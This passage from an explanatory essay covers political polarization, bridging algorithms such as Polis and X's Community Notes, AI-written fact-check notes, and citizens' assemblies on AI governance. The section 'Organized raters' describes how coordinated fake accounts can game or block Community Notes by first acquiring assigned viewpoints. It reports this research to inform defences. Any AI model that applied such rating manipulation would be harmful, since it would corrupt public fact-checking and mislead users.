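Comparisons between countries include these wider effects but make causes much harder to identify. Boxell and colleagues combined 149 surveys from twelve rich democracies over four decades. Affective polarization rose in six of the countries, fastest in the United States, at 5.6 points per decade. It fell in Japan, Australia, Britain, Norway, Sweden and Germany, where internet use also spread.

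The split between countries where polarization rose and those where it fell is weaker evidence in the internet's favour than it looks, because much of the decline came before 2000. After that, the trend was upward in every country except Britain and Germany, though most of the countries with upward trends had too few surveys to rule out chance. In the United States, polarization grew by 2.8 points per decade before 2000 and by 9.3 afterwards. This timing is consistent with the internet having played a part.

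Still, polarization did not grow most in the countries where online news grew most. Polarization among politicians was a better predictor. With only twelve countries, this is weak evidence, and the influence could run from voters to politicians or in both directions. Eurofound's *Social cohesion and inclusive participation in a polarised Europe* (2025) identifies economic instability as the main driver of political polarization in Europe, but it gives social media a decisive role in lowering support for Ukraine, an issue on which X's algorithm also shifted American opinion. Social media may therefore affect views on particular issues more than the overall level of hostility.

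### When a hazard becomes a party badge

Polarization makes hazards harder to govern because passing rules usually requires compromise. Mehlhaff points out that when the parties' preferences are far apart, at least one side will see any middle ground as surrender, and legislatures then tend to deadlock. Dislike between the parties also makes compromise harder, because a legislator whose voters detest the other party takes a risk by supporting its bill, even if the legislator agrees with it.

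Americans' views on climate change split along party lines between the late 1990s and 2008. In Gallup polls from the late 1990s, just under half of both Democrats and Republicans said that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans, although the scientific evidence had grown stronger. Feed algorithms can't have started this divide, because Facebook had only recently opened to the public and Twitter did not introduce its algorithm until 2016. Party leaders, industry campaigns and partisan television were all active much earlier.

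Votes in Congress followed the same course. In 1990 a Republican president, George H. W. Bush, backed a law that cut acid rain by issuing power stations a limited number of tradable pollution permits. It passed by 401 votes to 25 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate. In 2009 a bill applying the same idea to greenhouse gases passed the House by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour. The Senate never voted on it. Party was one obstacle, but cutting carbon dioxide is also a far bigger job than cutting sulphur, and the country was in a deep recession. Still, the Republican candidate for president had campaigned on a similar scheme only a year earlier.

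Congress finally passed a large climate law in 2022 with no Republican votes. Three years later, a Republican majority ended or cut back many of the law's tax credits, and no Democrat voted for the changes.

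## Algorithms that look for agreement across camps

In a vote, a majority from one party counts the same as a majority drawn from both. One-party majorities passed the American climate law and then cut it back. Ranking posts by likes has the same limitation, since a post liked by 1,000 people in one camp ranks level with a post liked by 500 people in each camp.

*Bridging* means favouring content or statements that people from opposed camps both approve of. Stray and colleagues tried forms of it in their six-month feed experiment, but two other systems have longer records. Polis is an online tool for collecting opinions on a public question, and Community Notes lets users of X attach corrections to misleading posts. Both identify the camps from how people vote on these opinions or corrections, without asking their party.

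### How Polis finds common ground

An organizer opens a Polis conversation with a question, such as whether a city should allow driverless taxis. Participants write short statements, each expressing one opinion. Other participants see the statements one at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. They cannot reply to one another, so nobody gains attention by insulting others.

The votes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Many cells are empty because few people vote on everything. According to *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026), Polis fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. It then applies principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which the rows of a table differ most, and keeps the top two. Each participant becomes a point on a two-dimensional map, near others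 who voted similarly.

Next, a method called k-means sorts the points into groups. It places a few centres on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of the participants assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The software tries several numbers of groups.

Polis can then score each statement by its *group-informed consensus*. For each group, it estimates the chance that a random member would agree with the statement as

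(agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

and multiplies the estimates for all the groups together. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted, and keep it moderate when only a few people have.

Suppose Polis has sorted 100 people into a group of 80 and a group of 20, and everyone has voted on three statements.

| Statement | Agree, group of 80 | Agree, group of 20 | Agree overall | Consensus score |
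|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban driverless taxis | 76 | 2 | 78% | 77/82 × 3/22 = 0.13 |
| Make companies publish every crash | 60 | 15 | 75% | 61/82 × 16/22 = 0.54 |
| Let companies write their own safety rules | 8 | 18 | 26% | 9/82 × 19/22 = 0.09 |

The ban has the most supporters, but the proposal to publish crashes scores four times as high. Twenty people were enough to keep the ban from ranking first. *Group Informed Consensus*, by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, presents this as a defence against the "tyranny of the majority".

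According to the same page, the score depends heavily on how the software draws the groups. If it had put all 100 people in one group, the ban would have come first, with a score of 0.77 against 0.75 for publishing crashes. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, reports that a recalculation gave the same number of groups as Polis in only 70 of the 112 conversations where both figures were available.

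*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* adds that filling in missing votes assigns people opinions they never expressed, and that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data. Some participants may be placed in a group whose centre is far from their own views. An official who plans to act on a Polis result should therefore check that the top-ranked statements stay at the top when participants are grouped differently.

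### How Community Notes scores a note

Twitter, now X, began testing Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note to explain why, usually with a link to a source. Other contributors rate the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The scoring model, which *Birdwatch* (2022) describes in its original form, predicts each rating as a sum:

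predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average of all ratings. The rater term, i_u, is high for people who call most notes helpful. The note term, i_n, is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, f_u, by the note's viewpoint, f_n, which raises the predicted rating when the two have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.

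The software starts with rough guesses for all these numbers and adjusts them until its predictions fit the real ratings as closely as possible. It ends up assigning similar viewpoint numbers to people who tend to rate the same notes alike.

For each note, the model in effect fits a straight line to a chart of raters' ratings against their viewpoints. The slope of the line is the note's viewpoint, and its height at viewpoint zero, measured from the general average, is the note term. A note that one camp rates highly and the other rates poorly produces a steep line that isn't high at viewpoint zero.

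X's main scoring model approves a note only if its note term is at least 0.40 and its viewpoint lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose the general average is 0.3, no rater is unusually generous, and the two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1 (real values are smaller). Suppose also that ninety raters come from one camp and ten from the other.

| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the 90 raters at +1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
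| Average rating from the 10 raters at −1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Average rating from all 100 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Note term | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Result | Hidden | Shown |

For the partisan note, 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 gives the first camp's rating of 1.0, and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 gives the second camp's rating of 0. Another thousand favorable ratings from the first camp would not help the note, because the line already passes through 1.0 at that camp's viewpoint. Only better ratings from the second camp would raise the line's midpoint.

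The real model also penalizes large values, and it penalizes the note term five times as heavily as the viewpoints. When either a shared viewpoint or a helpful note could explain a set of good ratings, the model therefore tends to attribute them to the viewpoint. The penalty also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that the penalty works like adding about nine imaginary ratings from people who found the note no better than average. To stay above 0.40 with that reduction, the bridging note would need at least 72 ratings like the ones it has.

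### Accurate notes, seen late

The notes that pass this test are mostly accurate, at least on one well-studied subject. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024 Matthew Allen and colleagues examined notes about Covid-19 vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate. Contributors writing about vaccines can draw on a large medical literature, but they would have much less to cite for a new chemical or device.

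X showed only 8.3% of the notes proposed between January 2021 and January 2025, with an average delay of 26 hours, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The share has since risen slightly. In Laprevotte's data, X showed 10.7% of the notes that people and AI programs wrote between November 2025 and August 2026 (91,670 of 857,256).

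Some of the hidden notes deserve to stay hidden, but many stay hidden because people stop rating them. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that met all the main model's requirements except the 0.40 threshold. A third of them would have passed if they had kept receiving similar ratings. Among the older notes in that third, 44% received no ratings from established raters after the first day.

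A computer simulation by Truong and colleagues also suggests that missing ratings are a major reason the algorithm withholds helpful notes. When 2,000 simulated raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of the helpful ones. When ratings were as sparse as on X, it withheld more than 40% of them in every scenario the researchers tested.

The delay greatly reduces a note's effect. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues, cited by Miller and colleagues, found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. But about 80% of a post's engagement has usually happened by then, according to research that Laprevotte cites. Suppose a false post would have received 100 reposts without a note. If 80 come before the note and the note cuts the remaining 20 to 11, the total is 91, only 9% fewer.

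*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes two analyses by Yuwei Chuai and colleagues that seem to conflict. One found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61% on average, while the other found that Community Notes had no effect on engagement with misinformation. The results differ partly because most misleading posts get a note late or never, so notes can work well on the posts that carry them while the program as a whole changes little.

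Notes also seem to correct individual posts without making their authors less likely to post misleading material later. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compares users whose posts received a public note with similar users whose posts had proposed notes that stayed hidden. In more than 20 months of data, the corrected users showed no detectable reduction in later misleading posts relative to the comparison group.

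### Meta's version

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop paying professional fact-checkers in the United States and introduce its own community notes, based on X's published algorithm. Meta could push a post down the feed if fact-checkers rated it false, but a note does not affect how widely Meta distributes the post. Contributors can, however, add notes to politicians' posts, which Meta did not let fact-checkers label.

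By September 2026, Meta's Community Notes program had 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 published notes (Mündges, 2026, *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*). That is about one note for every 28 contributors. That month, Meta began testing the program in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America.

Volunteers and professionals choose different posts to correct. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) checked posts that the news agency AFP's American bureau had debunked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram carried a Community Note, compared with 20.5% on X. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under the fact-checking program, and that its notes are newer than X's and need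 time.

Both figures may be right, but more labels don't make up for missing the claims that do the most harm. Mantzarlis (2026) also collected 6,519 notes from the month before the 2026 American midterm elections in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*. About a quarter concerned US politics, and many offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact. Meta has not published the ratings or the rejected notes, so outsiders cannot calculate its delays or error rates as they can for X.

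### Notes written by AI

X has let AI programs propose notes since September 2025, but only people rate them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had suggested this as a way to increase the supply of notes while human raters still decide which ones appear. A year later, X was showing 86% more notes each day, according to Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for the company.

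One program, the Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes that X showed in June 2026. It looks for posts that users have asked about, drafts several notes, and discards those that seem unlikely to pass. After submitting a note, it checks the ratings every minute and deletes the note if early raters dislike it. Its notes therefore received only 22% of all ratings. Among posts with a public note, 42% had no human-written proposal. Many of those posts would probably have gone uncorrected, though some people may not have written a note because an AI note was already there.

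An independent field test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), had less striking results. X showed 13.1% of the AI program's notes and 18.0% of human notes, but raters judged only 1.1% of the AI notes unhelpful, compared with 4.1% of the human notes. This comparison probably understates the quality of the AI notes, because they were submitted later and collected fewer ratings, which the scoring model penalizes.

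As the supply of notes has grown, the writing has become concentrated among a few AI writers. DiResta (2026) points out in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six that dominate the program. According to Miller and colleagues, the Community Writer has no special access, follows the same rules as outside AI writers, and runs on published code. Raters can reject anything it writes, but they can't approve a note that nobody has proposed. If one AI writer overlooks a kind of error, that error goes unaddressed in half the supply of successful notes.

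### When both camps are wrong

Bridging algorithms measure approval, and people in opposed camps can approve of the same mistake. In late March 2020, a note citing WHO's announcement that Covid-19 was not airborne might well have won support from both left and right. X would then have attached it to posts by the aerosol scientists who turned out to be correct.

In terms of the jury theorem, bridging removes one source of correlated error, the tendency of each camp to believe what suits it. It does not correct errors that both camps copy from the same official statement or faulty study. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, describes a related danger in its opinion *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*. If several majority groups share a false belief about a minority, their agreement could lead to a misleading or harmful note being published.

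The note systems on Meta and X have good safeguards for cases where reliable evidence already exists. Laprevotte points out that small, politically balanced groups of ordinary people have matched professional fact-checkers in accuracy. Meta requires a supporting link with every note, and X keeps rescoring a note for two weeks, so raters who learn of a mistake can have it taken down. But when a hazard is new, the professionals may also be wrong, and two weeks is far too short, as the dispute over airborne spread showed.

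### Warnings that divide people

A true warning can also fail because one camp rejects it. In Gallup's 2008 poll, about 75% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans said the effects of global warming had begun. If the two parties were groups on Polis, that statement would score about 0.75 × 0.40, or 0.30. A vague call for more research with 75% support in each party would have scored 0.56, so a feed that ranked posts by this score would have placed it above the warning.

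Community Notes does less harm in such a case, because a post stays where it is if raters can't agree on a note. But a false post then also goes uncorrected. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that the monitoring company NewsGuard found no note on 93.1% of the false claims about the midterms it examined. VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* describes research by the think tank Demos, which found that notes were largely invisible to users during the British riots of summer 2024.

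Part of this problem is slowness, which a better rule could reduce. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes that X has already published. The measures include support, opposition and the number of raters on each side. In a replay of X's data, adding this rule to the existing system would have shown 39% more notes. When both systems approved a note, the new rule typically did so about an hour sooner. Users whom X had picked at random rated the extra notes about as helpful as those that only X's system had approved. The rule would help notes that too few people rated, but would do little for those that one camp firmly opposes.

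The camps that matter for a hazard may also differ from the ones the software finds. X's main model places everyone on a single scale, which reflects whatever divides raters most. An expert who advised the Oversight Board gave the example of a country where contributors disagree mainly about a football star, so the algorithm would reward agreement between rival fans. A dispute over a chemical plant might divide its neighbours from its workers, with supporters of both parties on each side. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) fits the model to X's data with two scales and finds that the note term still separates published notes from rejected ones. This result is reassuring for X as a whole, but less so for a local dispute among a few hundred raters.

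Most participants in the Oversight Board's consultations wanted notes to work alongside professional fact-checkers, who can correct a dangerous claim without waiting for the camps to agree. Public health warnings also need a channel that doesn't depend on that agreement.

### Organized raters

Bridging is harder to manipulate than a simple vote, because a thousand fake accounts with the same viewpoint add little. An attacker has to make the accounts appear to disagree. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) show how this could work in *Gaming Consensus*. Each account first rates ordinary notes as a member of one camp or the other would, until the model assigns it the desired viewpoint. Then all the accounts rate the target note as helpful, and the model counts their ratings as agreement across camps.

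In a simulation, 100 accounts spread themselves across most of the range of viewpoints by rating 100 notes each. They could then lift up to 10.7% of the notes with below-average scores over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings. A "not helpful" rating could sometimes raise a note's score, because when nearly all the raters are on one side, a low rating from the far end of that side can tilt the line fitted to the ratings and raise it at the middle of the range of viewpoints.

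Blocking a note may be easier still. X's software ignores raters who often disagree with the final outcomes, and in simulations by Truong and colleagues this filter worked well while such raters were rare. Once about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, they changed the outcomes, so the filter no longer excluded them and no helpful notes got through. Indicator's *inside a pro conservative influence operation on community notes* describes a coordinated effort that seems to have removed notes from 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, and other Conservative accounts.

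X has added further defences that look for groups of accounts that rate together and briefly hold back new notes to collect more ratings. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work for X, say the company has also introduced protections against the attack they discovered. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose giving more influence to raters with a better record, since the present model counts everyone equally after adjusting for viewpoint. The Oversight Board advised Meta to stay out of countries with a history of large disinformation networks until it can show that its defences work. In its reply, *Community Notes PAO*, Meta promises to consider the Board's criteria but doesn't rule out any country.

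Defences against one kind of attack can make another easier. In Laprevotte's tests, a single established account could block 24.4% of the notes it targeted under the current system, while five accounts working together could push through 4.0%. Adding the proposed faster rule would cut blocking to 5.6% but raise the share pushed through to 17.7%.

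## Organized deliberation and its effect on decisions

Statements that opposed camps both approve of do not affect how a technology is governed until someone with power acts on them. Organizers of deliberation, in which people study a question and weigh the options before deciding, often report that participants learned something or warmed to one another. These changes of opinion are easier to show than a changed decision, which requires an official or a company to do something it would not otherwise have done.

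### vTaiwan and the Uber rules

Taiwan has one of the longest records of using online deliberation to write rules. In March 2014 students occupied its parliament for about three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China. That December a minister, Jaclyn Tsai, asked g0v, a community of volunteer programmers, to build a place where citizens could discuss new laws. The volunteers, including Audrey Tang, launched vTaiwan in early 2015.

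A question passed through four stages. Someone proposed it at an open meeting, and it advanced only if a ministry agreed to take part. The volunteers then published background material and gathered opinions online, often with Polis. Next, officials, companies and experts met to discuss the points of agreement, while the public watched a live broadcast and sent in comments. Finally, the ministry drafted a rule or explained why it would not.

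In 2015 vTaiwan discussed UberX, a service that let people without a taxi licence carry passengers in their own cars. Taxi drivers were protesting, and the transport ministry considered the service illegal. Participants voted on statements in Polis for about four weeks and split into two main groups, one for Uber and one against. Statements that took a side won approval only from that side, so people who wanted wider support began writing about safety, insurance and quality. 95% agreed that the government should use the occasion to make taxi companies match Uber's standard of service.

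The government pledged in May 2016 to adopt the points of agreement, and in October it created a new class of taxi. These cars could take bookings through an app and be any colour, but their drivers needed a professional licence and their fares could not undercut ordinary taxis.

Uber kept using unlicensed drivers. Parliament raised the maximum fine to NT$25 million (about US$800,000), and the company suspended its service in February 2017, then returned two months later with cars from rental firms. In 2019 the ministry banned rental firms from charging by the trip, and Uber moved its drivers into the new taxi class. The deliberation produced a compromise within weeks and a rule within about 14 months, but getting Uber to follow the rule took four years, heavy fines and a ban.

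The ministry might have reached the same compromise without vTaiwan, since California created a legal category for ride-hailing companies in 2013 through ordinary hearings. vTaiwan probably contributed by showing officials, early and in public, which terms most people on both sides would accept.

### Why vTaiwan faded

By August 2018 the volunteers had taken 26 questions through the process, and they reported that 80% had led to decisive government action. One such action was a law that lets financial companies test new products under supervision. Other actions had less effect. About 450 people discussed online alcohol sales and agreed on safeguards within weeks. The government wrote these into a draft bill, but selling alcohol online remained illegal.

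The 80% figure is also weak evidence that the discussions affected decisions. A ministry that volunteers for a public discussion has usually already decided to do something about the subject, so the success rate would be high even if the discussion changed nothing. A fair test would compare these 26 questions with similar ones that ministries handled alone, which nobody seems to have done.

vTaiwan did little after 2018. Tsai had left office in 2016, the volunteers were tired, and the pandemic later stopped their weekly meetings. No law obliged a ministry to use the process or to follow its results. Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped to start vTaiwan, told MIT Technology Review in 2018 that this was its great flaw. Much more of the public used Join, the government's own platform, where an agency must reply to any petition that collects 5,000 signatures. The agency can still refuse the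 request, but the duty to reply doesn't depend on having a sympathetic minister.

The vTaiwan process was also never used for Taiwan's most divisive questions. It dealt mainly with the digital economy, where a deal could leave most people better off. In November 2018 Taiwanese voters decided on nuclear power and same-sex marriage in referendums, and neither question had gone through vTaiwan. A dispute over reactors is much closer to governing a risky technology than a dispute over taxis is, because people who consider a reactor intolerable have less to bargain over.

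### A machine that drafts group statements

Polis can find agreement only on statements that participants have written. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI system that writes new ones. They named it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free and equal people could reach agreement through argument.

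The system worked with small groups, usually of about five people, on questions such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. Each member typed an opinion in private. A language model used all the opinions to draft several possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined those predictions to pick the best ones. The members ranked the selected drafts and wrote criticisms of the winner. The first model then drafted revised statements using the opinions and the criticisms, and the members voted again.

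The voting rule compares drafts in pairs, so it favours majorities. Suppose three of five members like both drafts but prefer draft A, while the other two reject A and accept B. Draft A wins by three votes to two. If the three and the two were separate groups on Polis, B would score 0.60 (4/5 × 3/4) and A only 0.20 (4/5 × 1/4). The round of criticism seems to reduce the majority's advantage. The researchers analysed the texts and found that successful statements kept the majority's position but included points from the dissenters.

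The experiments involved 5,734 people. One compared the system with human mediators, using 439 people in groups of six. The researchers picked one member of each group at random to write the group's statement and paid a bonus for doing it well. The other members preferred the system's statement 56% of the time. Across the study, agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after they used the system. It also worked with an online assembly of 200 people who matched the British population.

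A 56% preference is a modest win over untrained mediators, and the study didn't test professional facilitators. Members didn't talk to one another, so the study tested drafting more than discussion. Nobody checked whether the opinions were factually correct, so the machine could have produced a clear, popular statement of a shared mistake. No official had promised to use the results.

### Three consultations about AI

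Organizers have since made AI the subject of deliberation as well as a tool for it.

| | Who convened it | Who had to respond | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public principles for an AI model, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | Nobody, since Anthropic could use or ignore the results | Anthropic added one principle to its training in 2024 |
| Taiwan's online assembly, 2024 | The Ministry of Digital Affairs | The ministry, by its own choice | Parliament passed rules on scam advertising four months later |
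| Snohomish County, Washington, 2026 | Civic Genius, a non-profit programme, with the county council's support | The council, which had agreed to receive and answer the proposals | The council recognized the work and promised to consider it |

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written list of principles called a constitution. In 2023 it asked roughly 1,000 Americans what the list should contain. They submitted 1,127 statements on Polis and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a second constitution, about half of which overlapped with its own. It then trained a small model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the other on a standard test and did about as well on language and mathematics.

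Anthropic later added a principle from this exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. But the company chose the question, edited the statements and decided which result to keep. Participants also had no briefing or discussion, so the exercise showed which principles they already approved of.

Taiwan's citizens' assembly dealt with advertisements that used AI-generated likenesses of famous people to sell fake investments. Tang, by then the digital minister, wanted public backing for a response because, as Tang has explained, the country could not resort to top-down censorship. The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose 447 respondents to match the makeup of the population.

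The participants met by video in 44 groups of about ten. According to Tang, software in each room showed a transcript, summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and limited interruptions to five seconds. A group could put forward only ideas that all its members could accept, which kept the most drastic proposals from going further.

Requiring that everyone at a table can live with an idea is a strict rule. If nobody changed their mind, an idea that 5% of the population could not live with would pass at about 60% of randomly selected tables of ten (0.95^10). For an idea that 20% could not live with, the figure drops to 11%. The rule blocks most extreme ideas, but it would also usually block a necessary measure that a fifth of the public hates, unless its supporters could persuade people in the room.

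The remaining ideas included making platforms verify advertisers and share liability for victims' losses. In July 2024 parliament passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify advertisers and remove fraudulent advertisements, and the ministry fined Meta under it in 2025. Parliament had already imposed duties on platforms over investment advertisements in 2023, so the assembly probably helped to widen and speed up an existing policy. The ministry could also cite the assembly's agreement in answer to companies that called the rules censorship.

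### What happened in Snohomish County

A citizens' assembly, or civic assembly, is a group of residents chosen by lot who study a question and make recommendations. Snohomish County, north of Seattle, has about 870,000 residents and is the largest American jurisdiction to have held one, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. The county's assembly followed local news reports that officials were using ChatGPT to answer e-mails and draft policy.

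Civic Genius mailed 15,000 invitations and selected 40 people who reflected the county's population. Thirty-two came on the first day and 29 finished, according to *A New Way to Hear from the Public* on Katherine Barrett and Richard Greene's website. Each received $500 for about 40 hours of work, and five foundations paid for the project.

They met over three weekends in May and June. They first heard from experts and studied the AI tools that the county already used, including one that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. On the second weekend they acted out scenes, such as a caller having a heart attack and trying to get help from an AI phone system that was slow to understand. They then wrote proposals on the classroom walls and argued over details. For example, one group wanted the county to drop any system with an error rate above 15%, while others thought 5% was the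 right limit.

The Snohomish County assembly passed 35 recommendations, each of which needed 80% support. It asked for humans to make all final decisions, for a clear notice whenever residents are dealing with an AI system, and for a board of experts, residents and staff to oversee the county's AI. Participants' opinions shifted, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). A software engineer who used AI daily came to give more weight to its social effects, and a participant who had hoped to "stop everything" came to see AI's value for translation.

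A proposal that AI should help employees and not replace whole departments or job classes failed with 79% support. If all 29 people voted, it received 23 votes, one short of the 24 needed. The threshold kept out weakly supported ideas, but it also meant one person could decide the most contested question about jobs.

The Snohomish County civic assembly on AI presented its report on 8 July 2026. The county council had agreed in advance to receive and respond to the proposals, according to *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* by Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for direct democracy. Councillors had also told KNKX that they would consider adopting the proposals into law. They then recognized the assembly's work, as Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*. This is a firmer start than most consultations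 get, but recognition does not commit the council to adopting the proposals.

Other assemblies have had a stronger link to a decision. In Fort Collins, Colorado, voters confirmed an assembly's recommendations in a public vote, which Lukensmeyer (2026) describes as a first in American history.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

The political scientist Hélène Landemore wants to use the same method to govern AI worldwide. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) argued for governing AI with randomly chosen citizens. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said that development should slow down. Within two weeks, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) proposed a worldwide citizens' assembly, independent of the companies and of national governments, to help slow it.

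The argument starts from a problem in game theory called the stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, while each can catch a hare alone. Everybody prefers a share of the stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will settle for a hare. The stag stands for a slowdown long enough to make frontier AI safe, meaning the most capable models of the time. The hare is the lead that one company or country gains by racing ahead.

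Suppose a slowdown that everyone keeps to is worth 4 to each company, racing is worth 3 whatever the others do, and slowing down while a rival races is worth 0. A company should slow down only if it thinks there is more than a 75% chance that everyone else will too. If it has four rivals and thinks each is independently 90% likely to comply, the chance that all four do is about 66%, so it should race. If it thinks each is 95% likely to comply, the chance is about 81%, so it should slow down.

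Landemore and Tang therefore think the race needs assurance more than coercion. Assurance requires verification, so that everyone can see who is complying, and a witness that all sides trust. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access to their systems, but a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators the companies bring in to apply the companies' own thresholds. An assembly with members from around the world is meant to be a more credible witness.

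The argument depends on the value of winning. If racing ahead while everyone else slows down is worth 5 instead of 3, each company does better by racing, whatever it expects the others to do. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and trust can't change the outcome without penalties or rewards. Public statements by company heads fit the stag hunt, but a company that intended to race could make the same statements. Governments that see AI as a military advantage may well value a lead more than a shared slowdown.

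### Objections to assemblies

The public does not elect the members of an assembly and cannot vote them out. Supporters reply that a lottery gives everyone the same chance to serve and leaves members with no donors or party to please. They also point to how people make these decisions now. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026 and a standards body that three companies are building for themselves. Neither came from a public vote or a transparent process.

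An assembly looks more legitimate than a private meeting, but it is unclear how its legitimacy compares with that of an elected legislature. Legitimacy is harder to establish for a global assembly. If it had 1,000 members, each would stand for about eight million people, and members from authoritarian countries might not feel free to disagree with their governments.

Whoever chooses the experts can also influence the result. In Snohomish, the speakers included a city councillor who worked for Dell and the head of Civic Marketplace, a company that serves government buyers. Civic Marketplace later sponsored Barrett and Greene's favourable article about the assembly. No county employee spoke, because the county executive wanted to protect the assembly's independence. Several members, however, wanted to question the people who would have to follow their rules. One participant complained that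 facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centres.

Letting opposing sides name speakers and members call their own witnesses can reduce the organizers' influence over what members hear. In Snohomish, members who cared about data centres wrote their own recommendations, and the facilitators eventually agreed to attach them to the report. Still, members who share one briefing tend to share its mistakes, so 80% agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks.

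Cost is a smaller problem for local assemblies than for national ones. Stipends in Snohomish would have totaled $20,000 even if all 40 people selected had finished, not counting staff, letters and rooms. France's climate convention of 2019–20, with 150 members, cost more than €5 million. That is small compared with the cost of a badly designed national law, but a government can't spend that much on every new AI product.

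Time limits organized deliberation more than money does. About eleven months passed between the first news reports on AI in Washington's local governments and the Snohomish report. A panel of about 150 Europeans took three months to produce 23 recommendations on democracy, AI and other subjects, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* (2026). Both are too slow for an emergency. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies set limits beforehand within which officials can act quickly, and judge afterwards whether the officials kept to them. That would work for foreseeable emergencies, such as a dangerous model leaking, but much less well for a surprise.

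Enforcement is hardest at the global level. A county council can pass a law, but a global assembly has no world legislature to advise. In 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people chosen by lottery presented its proposals at the UN climate summit in Glasgow, but the negotiators had no duty to respond. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants to give citizen deliberation a formal place in international AI governance and has sent recommendations to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. That dialogue has no power to halt a training run, however, and *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the UN set it up to build shared agreement between countries.

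The non-profit DemocracyNext has called on the European Union to give legal force to the recommendations of a global assembly on AI. This would make them binding in one large market, but the EU would decide how much of the world's advice to follow. Landemore and Tang argue that no enforcer is needed because AI development is a stag hunt, a situation in which each party does best by cooperating as long as the others do. Whether that is true depends on how much a lead in AI is worth.

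### What the internet adds

Deliberation changed national decisions before anyone moved it online. In Ireland, a polling company recruited 99 citizens at random, and they met over five weekends in 2016–17 to discuss the constitutional ban on abortion. In the final votes, 64% supported allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. Parliament had created the assembly and promised to respond to it. A parliamentary committee studied the report, the government called a referendum, and 66.4% of voters chose to remove the ban in May 2018. Polls already showed support for some reform, but politicians had avoided the subject for decades, and the assembly gave them a proposal and a reason to act.

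Face-to-face deliberation can also soften partisan hostility. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought about 500 American voters to Texas for a long weekend of briefings and moderated small-group discussion. Participants' feelings towards the other party warmed by more than ten points on a 100-point scale. When Piccardi and colleagues hid hostile posts on X for a week, feelings warmed by about two points. The comparison is rough, because people who give up a weekend to talk politics are unusual and the researchers questioned them immediately afterwards.

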